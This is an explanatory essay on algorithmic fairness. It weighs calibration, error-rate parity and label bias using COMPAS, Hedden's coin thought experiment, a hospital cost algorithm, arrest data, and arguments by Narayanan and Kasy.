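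Another way to equalize false positive rates is to make the predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into ever larger groups and gave each person the group's average score. They measured accuracy by how often a randomly chosen reoffender scores above a randomly chosen non-reoffender, which would be 50% with guessing. The false positive rates became equal only when that figure had fallen from 76% to 57%. Such a system detains unlucky Black defendants rather than the most dangerous ones.

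A court still harms a person it wrongly detains. The philosopher Robert Long, who argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, accepts that such a person can complain of an error. But he thinks they can't use their group's false positive rate as proof that they ran a higher risk of wrongful detention because of their group. In the example, a harmless young defendant and a harmless older one with the same 50% risk both go to jail. His argument seems right as long as the risk estimates are right, and it is a good answer to anyone who treats the gap in false positive rates as the injury itself. It doesn't address the objection that the threshold for detention is too low for everybody.

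### Hedden's coins and rooms

The groups in these examples have different base rates, so the examples don't settle whether fairness requires equal error rates when base rates are the same. Brian Hedden's thought experiment in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* is meant to show that it doesn't.

Everyone in a population randomly receives a weighted coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, a predictor uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It is hard to find anything unfair in this method, because it ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact, and could not be expected to do worse than any other method.

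Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Assume that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. In room A, 9 of the 12 high coins and 1 of the 8 low coins land heads. In room B, 6 of the 10 high coins and 4 of the 10 low coins do. Ten of the 20 people in each room therefore get heads, so the base rates are equal.

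| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that prove correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
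| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Researchers have proposed equality on each of these ten measures as a requirement of fairness, and the predictor fails all ten. It meets only the calibration criterion on Hedden's list, since a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in either room. The gaps arise because most people in room A have a chance of heads fairly far from 50%, while everyone in room B has a chance close to 50%. A single fair predictor that fails a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary for fairness.

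Hedden then replaces the coins with people's behaviour. He considers any well-calibrated predictor of reoffending or loan default, even one that uses features past injustice may have shaped, and supposes that people are randomly assigned to two rooms. Depending on who ends up in which room, the predictor can again fail the ten tests, yet it is not unfair to anyone for being in room B.

Hedden's conclusion is narrower than some of its supporters suppose. He accepts that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and he thinks that calibration is at most necessary for fairness, not sufficient. He also says that race differs from room membership, since race has been a basis of oppression and affects the features a predictor uses. He advises looking for remedies outside the model. For example, a congestion charge falls hardest on poor drivers, but a city can keep the charge and cut taxes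 for low earners. Where such remedies are politically impossible, he allows that there may be good reason to alter or abandon even a fair algorithm.

### Replies to Hedden

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas COMPAS estimates a defendant's risk from what other defendants did. A court cannot release the same person many times to measure how often he reoffends. Viganò and colleagues compare an insurer that prices a driver on his own record with one that prices him on the accidents of people of his age and sex. In their view, judging people by the conduct of others fails to treat them as individuals and so needs a justification, part of which might be that errors fall proportionately on different groups. If so, equalized odds could be necessary for predictions about people even though it is not for predictions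 about coins.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, since a counterexample of one kind need not settle cases of another. But it shows only that equalized odds might be a requirement, not that it is one. Hertweck (2023), in a summary also titled *People are not coins*, says that the team disputes only the relevance of Hedden's argument to machine learning, not its correctness. Even that objection seems too strong, because the version with a reoffending predictor and people randomly assigned to rooms can already use data about other people. And if it is wrong to judge someone by other people's records, this wrongs everyone in both rooms, so it doesn't explain why the rooms should have the same error rates.

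Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues against calibration, the one criterion that Hedden doesn't reject. Each person belongs to many groups, which undermines the defence that calibration makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Hu imagines an algorithm that gives many people a score of 8. The predicted outcome occurs for 80% of the Black people with that score, and for the same share of white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, but for 92.5% of men and 67.5% of women. Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Her chance is 80% if we consider her race or her age, 67.5% if we consider her sex, and 70% if we consider all three. Calibration by race doesn't settle which number a judge should use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It doesn't arise with labelled coins, because nothing else about a person affects how the coin will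 land.

This objection succeeds against the slogan about meaning, and the COMPAS scores of men and women show that it applies to real systems. Hu also argues that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every possible group. Failing that standard is less worrying in practice, because some of those groups could be identified only after seeing which people the model got wrong. Her argument doesn't justify using error rates to test for bias either, and she thinks other group statistics face the same problem. If anything, it supports a stricter version of the accuracy view, in which a score should reflect everything relevant that is known about a person.

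Benjamin Eva has proposed a substitute, base rate tracking, which requires differences between groups' average scores to match the differences in their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that this requirement is strictly weaker than calibration. Hedden's predictor also meets it, because the average score in both rooms is 0.5. The requirement is weak enough that a score can meet it while exaggerating the risk of older drivers with good credit and understating the risk of older drivers with bad credit, provided the score is right for older drivers on average. As Hu observes, being right on average does little for a careful older driver with good credit.

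These replies weaken the case for calibration more than they weaken the case against error rates. A gap in selection rates, false positives or any other quantity in the table does not by itself prove that a model is biased.

### Discriminating with a calibrated score

The accuracy view is weakest when its supporters rely on calibration to show that a model is accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could use a perfectly calibrated score to do something very similar to redlining, the practice, now illegal in the United States, of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods where many Black people lived.

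Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from Eastside, of whom 800 are Black and 200 white, and 1,000 from Westside, where the numbers are reversed. Applicants with a steady income default 5% of the time and the others 30% of the time, whatever their race or neighbourhood. In Eastside 40% of applicants of each race have a steady income, and in Westside 80% do, so the default rate is 20% in Eastside and 10% in Westside. The bank lends to anyone whose estimated risk is below 15%. It can base that estimate on the neighbourhood alone, or it can ask about income.

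| | Score based on neighbourhood | Score based on income |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 200 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 |
| White applicants approved | 800 of 1,000 | 720 of 1,000 |
| Total loans | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Expected defaults | 100 | 60 |

Both scores are calibrated. Black and white applicants with the same neighbourhood score, whether 10% or 20%, default equally often. The bank also applies a single threshold to everyone. Yet with the neighbourhood score it turns away 320 Black applicants whose true risk is 5% and lends to 160 white applicants whose true risk is 30%. It makes fewer loans and has more defaults than it would with the other score, so it can't justify the neighbourhood score as a commercial necessity.

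The bank uses the same method that equalized false positive rates in Broward County. It merges safe and risky people and assigns them all their average risk. Whether this helps or hurts a group depends on which side of the threshold the average falls. A court that wanted to favour white defendants could assign them all their low average risk, so that it detained none of them. An inexperienced designer can cause the same effect without malice by leaving out an important predictor.

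A defender of the accuracy view can reply that the neighbourhood score is inaccurate and so fails the view's own test. Corbett-Davies and Goel say much the same, since their standard is the best possible estimate of risk. This is a good reply, but it makes the view much harder to use as a defence. A company can no longer clear its model by showing that equal scores go with equal outcomes. It has to show that it didn't ignore information that would have separated safe applicants from risky ones, and an outsider with only scores and outcomes can't check this.

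It also raises the question of how much information a company ought to gather. A bank that has never asked about income may have the best score its records allow. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that the builders of a model must consider its social harms as well as its performance, and can't leave those harms to policymakers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, they hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. The redlining bank fails this test because it could have asked applicants about their income. Hedden's predictor passes, even though it makes twice as many mistakes in room B, because nobody can know more about a coin than its true chance of heads.

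### Accurate about what

Even with the redlining case repaired, the view depends on accuracy being the right standard for the decision. Sometimes people think fairness requires ignoring a true difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, where every passenger's bag is scanned although some passengers pose less risk than others. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept that a single threshold may be wrong if detention does more damage in one community than in another, or if a lender's standards affect the long-run distribution of wealth. In such cases an accurate model can still be the wrong basis for a decision. *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* treats systematic error in predictions about a group and an unjust distribution of goods as separate problems with separate solutions. Miessler's shopping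 example concerns only whether a customer will buy a skin-whitening cream, not whether a shop should promote it to her.

The view also assumes that the recorded outcome is accurate. Stucchio's regression could correct for the unfair tests only because the grades were fair. If the professors had also marked Black students a third of a point too low, the weight on race would have been about zero. The regression's predictions would have matched the recorded grades for both groups while underrating Black students by as much as the professors did.

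## The view that the recorded outcomes are wrong

The professors in that example created label bias, which occurs when errors in the recorded outcome differ between groups. Testing the regression on held-out records wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the same professors marked those students too.

Some people think errors like this undermine both sides of the COMPAS dispute, because ProPublica's false positive rates and the reply that COMPAS was calibrated both rely on arrest data. Buyl and De Bie (2022) argue in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* that if the police watch one group more closely than another, arrests are a biased record of crime, and nobody can then measure a crime predictor's error rates properly.

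Faulty labels can even make a growing disparity look like a shrinking one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports experiments with software that traces the outlines of objects in pictures. The researchers deliberately corrupted some of the reference outlines but kept clean copies, so they could score the software against both. When they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75% on a set of celebrity photographs, the performance gap between groups narrowed from 11.4% to 10.0% measured against the corrupted outlines, but widened from 5.5% to 17.0% measured against the clean ones. Courts and hospitals rarely have the clean data needed to make this comparison.

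### Faithful records or equal groups

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities that matter to a decision from the records used to measure them. A college may want applicants with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but have only their answers to a survey. An employer may want to know how well an applicant understands a job, but use years of experience instead. Friedler and colleagues call the true qualities the construct space and the records the observed space. They count a procedure as fair if people who are close together in the construct space get similar decisions. Since nobody can observe that space directly, showing that a procedure is fair requires assumptions about it.

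One common assumption, which Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get", is that the records are close to the truth, so a college can correctly compare applicants' real ability to succeed using some combination of test scores and school grades. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that every group has nearly the same distribution of the quality being measured, so a large difference in the records must come from the way people made them. They cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college entrance test, worked differently for African American students. A college that assumes equality would attribute a racial gap in scores to the test.

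Each assumption justifies a different procedure. If the records are accurate, the college should treat applicants with similar records similarly, and pushing groups towards equal admission rates would be unfair to some individuals. Even then, no yes-or-no decision is perfectly fair by this definition, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. If the groups are alike but the records distort this, the college should aim for equal admission rates, as demographic parity requires, and treating similar records similarly would carry the distortion into its decisions. Friedler and colleagues conclude that no procedure works under both assumptions, and they ask researchers to state which one they are making.

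The two assumptions are extremes, and both can be false. Friedler and colleagues allow that records may exaggerate a real difference between groups. In that case, forcing equal results would be unfair to the group that really does better, and following the records would be unfair to the other group.

### One table, several worlds

If the police arrest everyone who reoffends, the invented court's table gives the true reoffending rates, 40% in group A and 30% in group B, and a high-risk mark means the same thing in both groups.

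Now suppose that 40% of each group reoffend, and that the police arrest every offender in A but only three in four in B, whether the person is marked high-risk or low-risk. B then has 400 offenders, and the police arrest 300 of them, as the table shows. The 150 arrests among B's 250 high-risk people represent 200 offenders, and so do the 150 arrests among its 750 low-risk people.

| | Group A | Group B, if police arrest every offender | Group B, if police arrest three in four |
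|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffend | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 33.3% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 50% | 50% |

If the police miss a quarter of B's offenders, the model is not calibrated for reoffending and understates the risk of people in B. A judge who treats equal marks as equal risk is then too lenient with them. When the missed offenders are counted, the false positive rate in A is four times the rate in B, rather than a little over twice. The gap grows even though the base rates are now equal, which many people expect to make such gaps disappear.

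No analysis of the court's file could show which of these worlds is real, because every count of marks and arrests is the same in both. More records of the same kind wouldn't help either. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018), which restates Friedler's assumptions in a simpler form, describes the same difficulty with rearrest and reoffending, because the true rate of reoffending usually can't be measured.

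The table is also consistent with the police arresting every offender in B and missing a quarter of those in A. Then 53% of A reoffend, as do 80% of A's high-risk people, and the model understates A's risk. If the police instead miss one in seven of B's offenders and none of A's, B's true rate is 35%, so the records are wrong and the groups still differ. Doubting the records therefore gives no reason to think that a model is biased against a particular group. Supporting that claim requires outside evidence about which outcomes are missing.

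### A hospital that predicted cost

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The paper examines a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers obtained scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

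Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The cause was the designers' decision to train the algorithm to predict a patient's medical costs in the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, for example, care cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and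 dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, an algorithm that predicted costs accurately would understate the needs of Black patients.

To test this, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

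| Label used in training | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three labels are defensible, and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. Yet the share of Black patients in the group that would get help was almost twice as high with one label as with another. This is strong evidence that the label caused the difference, because the models were otherwise identical.

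The same study also reports a larger figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients above the cut-off. That figure came from a simulation, not a retrained model. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. When the manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors, by contrast, had corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people actually enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random and 29.2% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

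The new labels are proxies too. A doctor has to diagnose a chronic condition before it appears in the records, and Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), so the records may still understate how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues also accept the health systems' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme. If that assumption is wrong, a count of illnesses is not the ideal label either.

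A defender of the accuracy view could reply that the algorithm predicted cost correctly and the hospital chose the wrong thing to predict. That is true, but it doesn't help a defence based on calibration, because an auditor who compared scores with recorded costs would have approved the algorithm. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that a model can meet the usual group fairness criteria and still predict the wrong quantity.

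*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), an account of fairness work at Facebook, distinguishes the choice of a label from errors in the label itself. The hospital's cost figures were correct, but treating them as a measure of need was a mistake. If a file lists an undetected offender as law-abiding, the recorded outcome itself is wrong. That is harder to fix because there may be no better column to use instead. Bakalar and colleagues also note that the hospital did not have to sacrifice efficiency for fairness, since a better label served both.

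### Arrest and offending

Critics of risk scores often assume that arrest records exaggerate offending by Black people, and for drug crime the evidence supports them. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. Several researchers therefore turned to arrests for violent crime, where the police have less discretion. Victims' descriptions of violent offenders also roughly match the racial make-up of those arrested.

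In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) checked whether arrests for violent crimes deserve that trust. They used police reports from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, selecting about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. They calculated how often these incidents led to an arrest.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
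|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

The police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders for every offence, with large gaps for robbery and assault. Most of the gap comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them, or both.

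The researchers also used regression to test whether race affected the chance of arrest among otherwise similar incidents. The estimated effect was small, and its size and even direction depended on which incidents they included. For example, white offenders were generally more likely to face arrest when the victim was white, but this pattern weakened or reversed when the victim was Black. The researchers concluded that this kind of regression can't isolate an effect of race.

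A risk score trained on arrests from both Tennessee cities would tend to underestimate reoffending among the kinds of people more common in Memphis, many of them Black. It would also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, since only about a quarter of reported rapes led to an arrest. Arrest records for robbery and assault, then, may err in the opposite direction from those for drug offences. A score that predicts any new arrest combines these errors, so the direction of its overall error depends partly on which offences make up the arrests.

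People report only about two in five violent crimes to the police, so the true share of offences that lead to arrest is much lower than the study's figures. Police also arrest some innocent people. The study's files have no identifiers for offenders, so nobody can use them to estimate how likely one person is to escape arrest over two years. The data show that arrest is an uneven measure of violence, but they don't provide a factor for correcting COMPAS.

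### When an extra input makes a score worse

If the label is good, giving a model more relevant information should improve its predictions, as the redlining example in the previous section assumed. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that this can fail when the label is biased. An extra input makes predictions of the true outcome worse if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with a higher rate of the recorded outcome but a lower rate of the true one, or the reverse.

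Their example is the amount of policing in a neighbourhood. An invented case with simpler numbers shows how the signs can differ. In each of two neighbourhoods, half the residents have an 80% chance of committing an offence each year and half have a 20% chance. The police arrest 75% of offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 25% in the other. A designer knows whether the police arrested each resident last year and wants to predict who will offend this year.

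| Neighbourhood and record | Chance of offending this year | Chance of arrest this year |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy policing, arrested last year | 68% | 51% |
| Heavy policing, not arrested | 39% | 29% |
| Light policing, arrested last year | 68% | 17% |
| Light policing, not arrested | 47% | 12% |

Among residents with no arrest last year, those in the heavily policed neighbourhood are less likely to offend than those in the other neighbourhood, because a clean record is better evidence of good behaviour where the police catch most offenders. But they are more likely to face arrest. A model that predicts arrest from neighbourhood and arrest record will give one of them a score of 29%, and will give 17% to someone from the other neighbourhood whom the police arrested last year. This ranking is wrong, because the first person has a 39% chance of offending and the second has a 68% chance. A model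 that used only the arrest record would rank these two people correctly.

This doesn't justify removing inputs whenever someone suspects label bias. The designer has to know how the input relates to the true outcome, and can't learn that from the recorded labels. In the redlining case, dropping income would harm the safe applicants, because income predicts both recorded and real default.

### Estimating what the record leaves out

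Researchers who can't observe the true outcome can still describe how the record came about. In the simplest model, with no wrongful arrests,

share of a group arrested = share who offend × share of offenders whom the police arrest

If a good survey found that the police arrest three in four of B's offenders at either risk level, the court could divide the recorded rate of 60% by 0.75 and conclude that 80% of B's high-risk people reoffend. If the survey's estimate of that share were a range from 70% to 90%, the court could conclude only that between 67% and 86% reoffend. This calculation is a small measurement model, which treats the true outcome as unknown and states how the recorded outcome depends on it.

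*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) applies the idea to diabetes. A survey asks people whether they have been diagnosed, but some people with diabetes haven't been. The researchers assume that uninsured people need worse symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them, and they set the size of that difference using public health research on how common the disease is. Their predictions were more accurate than those of an ordinary regression on diagnoses, which in effect assumes that everyone without a diagnosis is healthy. They also report that where dropping an input would improve a prediction, a measurement model can improve it further. The gain comes from the outside knowledge, and some quantities in such a model can't be estimated from the records, so Mikhaeil and colleagues advise researchers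 without strong evidence to try a range of values and see how much the predictions change.

Such a range test is called a sensitivity analysis. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova designed one that needs no assumption about which offenders escape arrest. Let *α* be the number of hidden reoffenders as a share of the group. The true false positive rate is lowest if all of them have high-risk marks and highest if none do. Write *f* for the share of the group with a high-risk mark and no arrest, and *n* for the share with no arrest at all. Then, as long as *α* is no larger than *f*,

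(*f* − *α*) / (*n* − *α*) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ *f* / (*n* − *α*)

In the invented court's group B, *f* is 0.1 and *n* is 0.7. If there are 100 hidden offenders, *α* is 0.1, and B's true false positive rate is between zero and 16.7%. By similar formulas, its false negative rate is between 37.5% and 62.5%, and the share of its high-risk people who reoffend is between 60% and 100%. Group A's false positive rate is 33.3% and its false negative rate is 25%, both outside B's ranges. So if the two groups offend equally and the police miss nobody in A, the gaps in error rates are real however the hidden offenders are split between high and low risk.

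Fogliato and colleagues found much the same in the COMPAS data. They assumed that white defendants reoffended as often as the records show Black defendants did, which would mean that 12% of white defendants reoffended without being recorded. For most ways of dividing these unrecorded reoffenders among the risk levels, the two racial gaps in error rates were larger than the recorded ones, and no division removed both. In the records, a white reoffender scores above a white non-reoffender about 69% of the time, but with that many unrecorded reoffenders the true figure could be anywhere from 51%, little better than chance, to 84%.

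Small amounts of undetected reoffending could overturn a finding that a score is calibrated, or a finding that it is not. Just 20 undetected white reoffenders, all with a score of 8, would make COMPAS fail a standard statistical test of calibration. On data from Pennsylvania, the researchers built a score that overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. That score could be calibrated for reoffending if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped detection. In the COMPAS case, 20 people among more than 2,000 white defendants can change the result of a test without much changing what a judge should believe. The Pennsylvania result matters more in practice, because an agency that adjusted the score to match arrests might introduce an error.

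Wide ranges are appropriate when little is known, and a researcher can narrow them only by assuming more. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces these bounds by computer and warns that unrealistic assumptions in a sensitivity analysis can create a false sense of security. Imposing a fairness requirement on the faulty labels doesn't avoid the problem. In the lending simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), every requirement that depended on the mismeasured outcome failed. Demographic parity, which doesn't use the outcome, removed all the disparities only when the error was a simple uniform shift.

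Better evidence has to come from outside the recorded outcomes. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) proposes using additional measurements that the source of the bias doesn't affect. For example, if a patient's costs are a biased measure of their health, a blood test can provide a second measure, provided the patient gets the test. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proposes basing models' predictions on criteria that experts define and tie to the outcome of interest. This moves some of the judgment from the people who made the old records to the people who write the criteria, who can at least explain and defend their choices.

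### A wrong record and an unjust world

A record can be correct and still reflect injustice. In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus describe employers who are less likely to hire disabled people, which makes it harder for them to repay their loans. If such a borrower defaults, the bank's entry is correct, whereas the court's file is missing many offences. Errors can also be in the inputs rather than the outcome. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a lender that measures job stability by days worked in the past three years, and so underrates women who took maternity leave.

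Whether a record is wrong can depend on how it is used. The hospital's cost figures accurately recorded unequal spending but were a poor measure of need. Changing the label helped because the hospital wanted to know about need and had other data on it. The bank has no such option if it wants to know who will repay. It could still lend to the disabled applicant and accept the expected loss, or a government could cover the loss or act against the employers, but none of these steps would correct an error in the bank's data.

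The assumption that "we're all equal" is ambiguous in the same way. Friedler and colleagues note that it can be a claim about people's present abilities, or a decision to treat groups as equal because their members aren't responsible for the differences. A college might believe that rich and poor applicants are equally well prepared and that its tests fail to show this, a belief that better tests could disprove. Or it might accept that poor applicants are less well prepared, blame their schools, and decide to admit both groups at about the same rate. Better tests have no bearing on that decision, though they could show how much extra teaching the new students will need.

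## The view that the algorithm is the wrong thing to examine

Some critics think much of the dispute over algorithmic bias is about choices, such as the college's decision about poor applicants, that no test of a model could show to be right or wrong. People who ask only whether the model is biased or its observers are mistaken overlook the decision the model is used to carry out, who made it, and how it affects people's lives.

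In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) argues that calling an algorithm fair or unfair applies a property to the wrong kind of thing. In his view, fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the institution, its staff and its appeals procedure, and a score's error rates describe only one component. He cites research by Megan Stevenson on Kentucky, where a new risk score for bail benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Within any one county, the two groups saw similar increases in release. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, which nobody could have discovered by studying the score.

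### A system with no disparity

Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, using a score that defendants find hard to understand or challenge. Some legal scholars think this fails to treat people as responsible agents. Narayanan doesn't take a side, but he is right that equal error rates wouldn't settle the matter.

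In one study he cites, Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even short periods in jail do grave harm, so detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify such people. If they are right, courts should not detain anyone on the basis of these scores, however accurate or evenly distributed the scores are.

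Hiring software raises a different problem, because a tool can be useless and still pass a fairness test. An employer who tossed a coin for each applicant would, on average, select half of each group, and half of the good and half of the bad candidates in each group, which satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested Retorio, which rates applicants from videos, the same video scored much higher with a bookshelf or a pair of glasses digitally added.

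Narayanan thinks such tools harm people even without a disparity, because applicants have to perform for a machine and guess what it scores highly. Employers use them mostly for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, so the burden falls on people with lower incomes. A fairness measure of a single system can't detect this. *The Technology of Outrage* suggests that complaints about bias often include grievances of this kind. People may resent having a machine assess their worth, or having nobody to appeal to when a loan officer says that nothing can be done.

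These examples show that a system can be unjust even if it produces no disparity, and few people who measure disparities would deny this. Narayanan also claims that bias audits distract from more important questions, but this claim has less support. He has evidence that vendors gain good publicity from the audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products work. However, he accepts that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform.

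His last argument is about how far to correct a disparity. In 2016 Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. Bloomberg found that the share of white residents whose neighbourhood qualified was more than double the share of Black residents. Narayanan considers Amazon's approach unjust because it perpetuates the effects of past discrimination. But he thinks the public should decide how far a delivery company must go to repair those effects, and that scholars who offer a formula are disguising a political choice as a technical one. He seems right that the public should have the final say. However, people can't debate the correction sensibly without knowing how large the gap is and what closing it would cost, and Amazon has to choose where to offer the service before they decide.

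### Fair according to whose goal

Many fairness tests take an organization's goal as given and check only whether the organization pursues it evenly. In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, the economist Kasy (2024) objects that this substitutes the decision-maker's interests for those of disadvantaged groups. He illustrates the objection with two hypothetical cases.

In the first case, a company uses an algorithm to promote the employees predicted to add most to profits. It promotes Emily and Greg, who are white, over Lakisha and Jamal, who are Black. The algorithm had predicted that Lakisha was more likely to have children and Jamal more likely to care for elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system is not discriminatory because it maximizes profits. In the second case, a university predicts applicants' grades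 and uses different cut-offs for different groups, to partly correct the underrepresentation of minority students. A rejected white applicant, John, complains, and an auditor finds the algorithm biased because it treated people with the same predicted grades differently. Only the company passes the test of treating people with the same predictions alike, although the university is the one reducing inequality.

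Kasy would instead estimate how a system changes people's welfare, such as their income or education, and give more weight to those who are worse off. He also offers a proof that fairness and profit largely coincide. Let *e* be the share of all hiring decisions that are mistaken, and let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the shares of all applicants who are unproductive members of the first and second group. Then

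gap in false positive rates ≤ *e* × (1/*q*₁ + 1/*q*₂)

If the employer makes almost no mistakes, both false positive rates are near zero, so they are nearly equal. But even a 1% rate of mistakes limits the gap only to eight percentage points when *q*₁ and *q*₂ are both a quarter. COMPAS was wrong about roughly a third of defendants, and at that rate the formula puts no limit on the gap. The court that used accurate risk estimates and a single threshold was also doing the best it could with its information, yet its false positive rates were 56% for younger defendants and 19% for older ones. So equalized odds can conflict sharply with a decision-maker's goal unless prediction is nearly perfect.

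Kasy's moral objection doesn't depend on the proof. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, describe an employer that at first knows only which group each applicant belongs to. Suppose that 60% of one group and 80% of the other would be productive, and that this makes hiring everyone worthwhile. The positive predictive values, meaning the share of hires in each group who are productive, are then 60% and 80%, which is unfair by a standard that requires them to be equal. If the employer learns to predict productivity perfectly, both values rise to 100%. The system is now fair by that standard, but 40% of the first group and 20% of the second have no job.

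They also ran a simulation with ProPublica's data. They estimated how scores affected time in jail, then compared the real scores with two alternatives. One subtracted a point from each Black defendant's score and added a point to each white defendant's. The other gave the highest score to everyone who was rearrested and the lowest to everyone else.

| Scores used | Positive predictive value (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) |
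|---|---|---|
| Shifted by one point | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 |
| Real scores | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 |

The real scores have more equal predictive values than the shifted ones, but they produce a racial gap in jail time that is almost twice as large, 23.5 days instead of about 12. Perfect prediction equalizes the predictive values and still leaves a gap of 23 days. It also makes jail time much more unequal across all defendants.

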